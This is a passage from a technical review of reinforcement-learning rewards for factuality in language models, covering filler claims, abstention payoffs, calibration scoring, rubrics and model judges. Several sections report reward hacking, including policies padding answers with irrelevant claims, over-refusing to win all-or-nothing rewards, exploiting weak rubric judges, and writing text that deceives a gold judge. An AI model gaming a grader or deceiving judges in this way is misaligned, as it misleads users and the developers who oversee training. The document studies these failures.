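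FactGRPO rewarded supported claims whether or not they were relevant, and the reward rose with the number of irrelevant ones, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, one version of the model wrote that it might not have any information, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer scored 0.84 on the precision term. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same version moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

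Training may not have added filler, even though the reward gives credit for it. Filler was about as common in the other models' long answers. Measured by how many claims the relevance filter removed, the average number of filler claims fell from 1.4 in the untrained model's biographies to 1.1 in FactGRPO's, and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on the broader requests. The original experiments are better evidence of reward hacking, because their win rate fell without the relevance term.

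KnowRL's reward has three parts, and only one of them worked for long answers. The model never earned the format reward because it never produced the required format. The fact check looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but free-form questions don't come with titles. The remaining part, a judge's verdict on whether the answer was correct, didn't stop the answers from becoming longer and less precise.

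FAITH's reward accepted any prediction that formed part of the reference answer, so an incomplete answer could earn full credit. But supervised training on short reference answers had already cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, so the reward probably didn't cause the shortening, though it didn't correct it either.

None of these rewards depended on whether a long answer covered what the question called for. FactGRPO's detail term counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are, and its judge compares the answer only with another answer from the same model. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) similarly criticizes scores based on claim checking. It proposes listing the information each answer should cover and basing the reward on that list.

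### How much the reproduction can show

The reproduction is weakest as a test of FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original's 3,700, and updated only an adapter (a small set of added parameters), while the original updated the whole model. In their first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run shows little about the effects of raising it. Precision improved by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the broader requests, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original. A full-length run might have come much closer to those gains, although the number of supported claims fell in the shorter run and rose in the original.

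The shared comparison used one small model and did each training run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if repeated. FLAME reused example answers from an older model, although the method is meant to use answers from the model being trained. Longer training or larger models could still produce real gains, but the lack of significant gains under these conditions makes the published numbers a poor guide to what a developer with a modest budget should expect.

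Binary RAR was not among the five methods. *Only Say What You Know* tested it and a close relative of FactGRPO's reward as baselines for a new method, using five models and five benchmarks. The average precision was:

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore, detail and relevance | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
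| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |

These changes are far smaller than the published ones. For Qwen3-8B on biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that binary RAR raised precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. In *Only Say What You Know*, precision with the same method fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two evaluations used different evidence and checkers, but that alone is unlikely to turn a 30-point gain into a small loss. The training probably differed too. *Only Say What You Know* gives the reward formulas for its baselines but not the amount of training, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

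Both Llama models improved on recall by 10 to 13 points, with similar gains under both rewards. Since binary RAR doesn't reward additional claims, something else probably caused the gains, perhaps the supervised stage that first taught these models to reason.

The largest model in these tests of online rewards has 14 billion parameters. It gained 2.2 points of precision from the VeriScore-based reward and 1.1 from binary RAR. These gains are too small to show whether the methods work better at larger scale. FLAME's 2.6-point gain at 70 billion parameters is the only replication here on a much larger model, and it came from offline training.

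Results in *Only Say What You Know* suggest that factuality scores can be more useful when training doesn't reduce an answer to a single number. The paper's method applies VeriScore to each step of a model's reasoning and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to omit anything that depends on unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer. This supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. On Qwen3-14B, it raised precision from 62.7% to 72.5% and lowered recall by only one point.

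The new method likely benefits from labels that identify which parts of an answer to keep. GRPO, by contrast, makes true claims in a low-scoring answer less likely along with the false ones. But the new method also used GPT-5, a much stronger model, to rewrite the training answers. GPT-5 also checked the claims in the final evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect which claims GPT-5 classifies as safe.

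## Rewards for guessing, abstaining and stating confidence

Factuality rewards can teach a model to say very little, and KnowRL's released model even declined 93% of the questions in one test. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing instead. Whether a model guesses or declines depends on the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

### When a guess is worth making

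Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. A right answer earns *r*, a wrong one earns *w*, and abstaining earns *a*. Answering is the better choice on average when

$$pr + (1-p)w > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a-w}{r-w}$$

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
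| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The first row is the usual RLVR reward. Answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random guess at a birthday. In the second row, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 50%, and the same birthday guess loses almost a full point. In the third row, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1, so answering is better only when *p* is above two thirds.

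Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods. The problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the predicted error rate on birthdays after pretraining is at least about 20%. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks use the payoffs in the first row. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may still score it below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

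Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence threshold *t* into the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (For 75% the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) Because the instructions state the threshold, a single model can adjust to it and be the best at every threshold. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

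Guessing certainly maximizes this kind of score, but whether that is why real models hallucinate is an empirical question, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training models under different scoring rules. They do have a suggestive comparison on SimpleQA, reported in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but if a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

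### Hallucination in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on whether the final answer is correct. In April 2025, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. Its reasoning model o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while its predecessor o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. If these are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% without a definite answer and o3 only about 8%. These results are consistent with more guessing, but OpenAI said only that o3 makes more claims overall and that the cause needed more research.

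In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. In four of the pairs, the reasoning model had only imitated the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The incentive to guess also can't be the whole explanation, because in one benchmark the model has to choose between two answers and can't abstain. Li and Ng read 200 cases from this benchmark in which R1 was wrong and its ordinary counterpart was right, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. They propose checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and reversing the advantage for a false sentence in a rewarded response.

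The cleanest evidence that the reward matters comes from a control experiment in *TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B was trained on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". On four benchmarks, without access to documents, right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. Before training, the model declined to answer about 15% of the questions. Afterwards it declined none, so on net, about two thirds of the abstentions became errors. When the model could consult retrieved documents, which make guesses more likely to be right, the same reward lowered wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%.

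Newer results suggest that longer reasoning does not itself cause more hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) still finds higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but a larger reasoning budget doesn't raise them. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and with the highest budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, however, rose from 7.2% to between 7.7% and 8.1%, with the largest increase in errors on questions about causes.

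Scores that penalize wrong answers have also improved greatly. The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version that drops questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

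Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon get their scores in different ways. Fable is right on 68% of the questions, the highest accuracy of any model, which implies that it is wrong on about 22%. The published figures for Carbon imply that it is right on about 59%, wrong on 5% and doesn't commit to an answer on the rest. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130. Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gets more answers right and more wrong, and has a slightly lower net score. Developers seldom publish the rewards they use in training, so benchmark scores can't show which change in training produced a given improvement.

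### A neutral reward for "I don't know"

TruthRL uses the payoffs in the second row of the table, which are +1 for a right response, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong response. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight responses, one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. With the two-valued reward, the right response has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a made-up answer. With the three-valued reward, the right response has an advantage of +1.98, the abstentions +0.54 and the wrong responses −0.90. If right responses outnumbered wrong ones, the abstentions would have a negative advantage.

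Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several different rewards, giving it retrieved documents to answer from. The table shows results on the CRAG benchmark, whose questions they also used for training. The thresholds were calculated from the formula above, and some of the percentages were calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
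| None | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| TruthRL with a rule-based verifier | 50% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

With the same model-based verifier, a higher threshold leads to more abstentions and fewer errors, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward is best, but their main score, right answers minus wrong answers, assigns the same values to each outcome as that reward. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a +0.5 reward for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the people who use the model.

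Averaged over four benchmarks, TruthRL gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the two-valued reward, which seems a good tradeoff for many uses. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, training with TruthRL led to 84.5% abstentions and wrong answers on the rest. The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. TruthRL raised the net score on CRAG by 32 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 11 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

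The last row of the table shows how much depends on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with simple rules, the policy stopped answering almost entirely. They say that the language model gives finer-grained verdicts. A likely mechanism is that the rules rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If a checker accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones at random, a model facing these payoffs should answer only when

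$$p > \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

If the checker rejects 40% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the confidence a model needs before answering beats abstaining rises from 50% to 83%. Once the checker rejects half of the right answers, answering never scores better than abstaining, however sure the model is. Under the ordinary reward, the same checker would mostly slow learning down. If the checker instead accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, the threshold falls to 37.5%.

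### Scoring the stated confidence

A reward for abstaining builds a single confidence threshold for answering into the model. If the model instead answers every question and states how confident it is, readers can choose their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) call their version of this approach reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

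If the answer has probability *p* of passing the check, the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[R] &= p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] \\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2 \end{aligned}$$

The second line is largest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. When *q* = *p*, the reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to pass.

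Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, this strategy earns 0, which is never more than *p*². Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't prevent this strategy, because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

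Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Ordinary training on correctness reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR reached 62.1% with an error of 0.03. On six other datasets, ordinary training increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, and RLCR reduced it to 0.21.

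A model that is right 63% of the time would get 0.37 by claiming certainty every time, and 0.46 fits the same pattern on the other datasets. The ordinary model's confidence also did no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. But a low calibration error can mean little, since a model could get one by stating 62% confidence for every answer. RLCR's confidence was more informative than that, because given one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one about 69% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

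Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. A stated confidence of 40% at least warns readers, but the warning is lost if somebody copies the answer without the number.

The *p* in the derivation is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, and the best confidence to state is therefore a forecast of the verdict. With the random errors described above, an answer whose probability of being true is *c* should get a stated confidence of

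$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,c$$

If a checker never accepts an error but rejects a fifth of true answers, a model that is certain should state 80% confidence. A developer who knows the checker's two error rates can correct for this, but no such correction works for systematic errors. A model trained against the source that calls Strassen "Wolfgang" does best by stating the wrong name with high confidence, and measuring calibration with the same checker would not reveal the problem. In the HotpotQA experiment, the checker accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so a calibration error of 0.03 means that the model had learned how often its answers would match.

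### Confidence in a long answer

A biography may contain six claims the model is sure of and two that it isn't. Declining the whole request would lose the six, so the model needs to decide claim by claim what to include. *Only Say What You Know* tested declining whole requests as a baseline, which lowered Qwen3-8B's average F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2. Kalai and colleagues' theory counts any response with a falsehood as an error, though they note that it would be natural to count degrees of hallucination.

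Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models at Peking University and Xiaomi on short- and long-form questions. A short answer earned 1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong and −0.2 if the format was unusable, while a refusal earned 0.1. An answer in a usable format therefore earned more on average than a refusal whenever its chance of being right was above 10%. Even this low threshold changed how often Qwen3-4B answered. On SimpleQA, where fewer than 4% of its attempts had been right, the share of questions it got wrong fell from 71% to 13%, mostly because it stopped answering. On TriviaQA, where it had been right about a third of the time, it still answered roughly three quarters of the questions. Models learned to refuse faster than they learned to answer correctly. With Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, wrong answers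 dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, and most of the gain in accuracy came later.

For a long answer, the main reward was 1 if a model judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise. A penalty of up to 0.2 discouraged answers with little detail. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, a five-claim answer with the full penalty has an expected reward of 0.97⁵ − 0.2, or 0.66, while a detailed answer with twenty claims has an expected reward of 0.97²⁰, or 0.54. The detailed answer does better only if each claim has more than about a 98% chance of passing. An all-or-nothing reward therefore sets a very high threshold for including a claim, and the threshold depends on how many other claims the answer makes.

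The trained models wrote less. On 100 biography prompts, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 5% to 44%. Refusals may account for most of the 44%, because human evaluators found that the trained model refused about 30% of these prompts, and Wang and colleagues count a refusal that makes no claims as fully correct. Even so, the number of supported claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. The tradeoff was worse on LongFact, a set of broader prompts on which 90% of the model's claims already had support before training. There, the average answer lost about six supported claims and only two unsupported ones.

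In calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, the model learns to mark the unreliable steps in its reasoning and to leave out or soften whatever depends on them. A step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported, so a reliable step can still contain an unsupported claim.

Training on the marks and the cautious, rewritten answers together worked much better than training on either alone. Qwen3-14B's average F1@K was 67.5 before training, 68.0 after training on the marks with the original answers, 69.7 after training on the rewritten answers without the marks, and 73.1 after training on both. Randomly switching marks from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter, so the model was using the marks to decide what to say. Across three Qwen models, training shortened the final answers by 56% to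 63% but the reasoning by only 3% to 13%.

Readers of the final answer don't see the marks, so they have to infer the model's doubts from softened wording or omissions. The marks predicted factuality better than an untrained model acting as judge. However, factuality here meant agreement with external evidence, and VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main evaluation. If Ilona Varga's ten years of teaching are recorded only in a school's paper archive, VeriScore will label the claim unsupported. A model that has learned to predict these labels will mark the step unreliable and leave the job out of her biography, and its measured calibration will improve.

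## Rubrics and model judges as checkers

Checking an answer claim by claim shows how many of its statements have support, but not whether they are the statements the question called for. Rubrics address the second point by listing weighted criteria for one prompt, and a model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. Developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to medicine, science and other subjects where many questions have no single answer to match.

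### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose the rubric for prompt *x* has *k* criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. The judge's verdict $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response *y* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a reference, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

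One of their published rubrics is for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The question also asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. Three of the seven criteria are:

| The response should | Weight |
|---|---|
| State that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | 5 |
| Contrast polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | 5 |
| Explain how immulcifiers could change solubility, with an example | 4 |

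If these three were the whole rubric, a response that met the first two would get 10/14, or 0.71. A response that met the last two but named benzene as the better solvent would get 9/14, or 0.64. Getting the main question wrong would lower the score only slightly more than leaving out a side issue.

A verifier that checks only whether something is present will reward hallucination and punish responses that point out a gap. For example, "immulcifier" appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifier". A response that says only this gets 0.71, while one that invents a class of chemicals called immulcifiers could get full marks. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics, include a warning about this problem.

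### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Compared with training in which the judge had no rubric, this method gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

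GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may reflect what this judge tends to accept. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

A second experiment, by Gunjal and colleagues, measured what the rubric added. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained with a judge that saw only the prompt and the answer scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers gave the highest score, 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, a rubric raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, nearly to the level reached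 with larger judges.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics can help even where an answer key exists, because they can reward sound reasoning as well as a correct result.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and uses no judge during training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, a language model picks out the key points in reference answers and a few keywords for each point. It also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, software finds the longest series of keywords that the response and a reference share in the same order, and divides its length by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. The content reward is the average of this ratio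 over all key points, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

On five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVRR averaged 31.1, compared with 28.3 for one trained with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 39.8 and 37.2. Computing the RLVRR reward added less than 1% to the cost of training.

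These are good results for such a simple check, but matching keywords is a poor test of truth. If the keywords for a key point are "boric acid", "ethanol" and "benzene", the false sentence "Boric acid is less soluble in ethanol than in benzene" gets full marks for that point. None of the five benchmarks measures how many of the statements in a long answer are true.

### What a stronger judge fixes

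A high rubric score can mislead if the judge applied the criteria wrongly or the criteria left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each subject had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

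A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

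| | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Late in the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge newly rewarded was wrong by the panel's standard. Repeating the run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies gave a similar rise of about 25 points.

Exploitation may not explain all of the rise. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers will credit some criteria by chance, and these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But other measurements suggest that training went wrong. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising. On HealthBench, this model peaked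 at 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

The weak judge therefore produced real gains for a while, and stopping earlier would have preserved more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose the stopping point without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the policy learned to write such answers without the rubric, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. A developer can use this gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which credits were wrong.

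GPT-5.4 helped to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer left unstated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim. An example would be crediting any discussion of the two solvents as a statement that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

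To check the panel's reliability, the researchers compared its members' grades with those of medical and science experts, who had marked criteria as passed or failed on a separate set of answers. They measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores on passes and on failures. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this test, the panel was clearly better than the weak judge but no better than the strong one, so some of the credits it rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct.

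### What the rubric leaves out

Even with the strong judge, training made answers worse in ways the rubric didn't capture. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained medical models, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

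| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the factual correctness scale, a score of 5 means one or two wrong claims and a score of 3 means three or four, so the drop corresponds to roughly one more wrong claim per answer.

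The answers had also grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims. But the number of these criteria an answer met had almost exactly zero correlation with the share of its claims that were wrong. A precision score might therefore show little harm, even though someone reading a single answer would see more false statements.

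The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably explain part of the preference for the untrained model. The result was also less one-sided on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers were shorter and the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

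Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward the absence of faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

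In the terms used for claim-by-claim scores, these rubrics measure recall but largely leave out precision. For example, one criterion rewards a response for correctly stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, but it doesn't penalize false claims elsewhere in the response. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every false statement a model might make. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left their model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that such criteria are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate the mistakes.

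This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, and they did only one run of each training setup. Models also gave the verdicts, and those models could share a bias, for instance about how long a medical answer should be.

### Changing the reward

Later experiments in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by adding a measure of precision to the reward, starting from the same base model and collection of rubrics. A language model splits each response into units of about a sentence, and a judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the criteria to be necessary. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests, and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score.

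Training with the usual reward produced answers that beat the untrained model's in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical test prompts, while training with the new reward raised this to 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The answers met about as many criteria as before and were much shorter.

This strongly supports the idea that the missing penalties caused much of the damage. It is weaker evidence about truthfulness, because a unit had to be both necessary and correct, so the improvement could come mostly from cutting unnecessary sentences. Ryu and colleagues also compared answers using the Scale AI judges' instructions, which favor short, accurate answers over long lists with errors.

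A criterion against false statements works only if the judge can recognize them. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well a general-purpose rubric separated correct medical answers from hallucinated ones, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Most of the separation came from criteria that require medical knowledge, such as factual accuracy, and little came from criteria such as relevance and completeness. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers added a training step that checks claims against evidence. They report fewer hallucinations, which they attribute mainly to the model keeping to what it already knew rather than learning new facts.

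*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up a rubric's criteria can itself make answers worse. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that training hadn't used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

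The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Grouping recovered a third of the loss, but shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. If the three boric acid criteria formed one group, naming the wrong solvent would reduce the reward to zero, however good the rest of the answer was. The full method also cancels a group's credit for certain serious faults, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

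A test on the untrained model's answers showed that the incentive existed before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The two explanations are compatible, because without penalties extra material does not lower the reward, and summing lets the points from that material make up for a missing decision.

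*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different remedy, leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a policy to rely on a fixed template, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict usually does better on a fixed test set. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether such judges are also better for training. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then used these models as judges to train policies.

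Policies trained with judges that didn't reason ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges and low scores from the gold judge. This happened with judges of every size, though it took longer with larger ones. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics from the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but didn't prevent the problem.

Policies trained with reasoning judges did well with the gold judge too. This was true even for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, although its agreement with the gold judge was 85.9, lower than that of the larger non-reasoning judge. As with the mathematics checkers, accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict what would happen in training.

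When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the apparent success was another form of reward hacking, in which the policies had learned to write text that deceived the gold judge instead of helping the user. In the case they studied most closely, all of the more than 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy. The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model from this case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy didn't stop it. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in other tests have accepted answers with no content.

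The Scale AI researchers measured exploitation by comparing the training judge with stronger judges. That comparison would have revealed little here, because both judges gave the policies high scores.

### How much a panel adds

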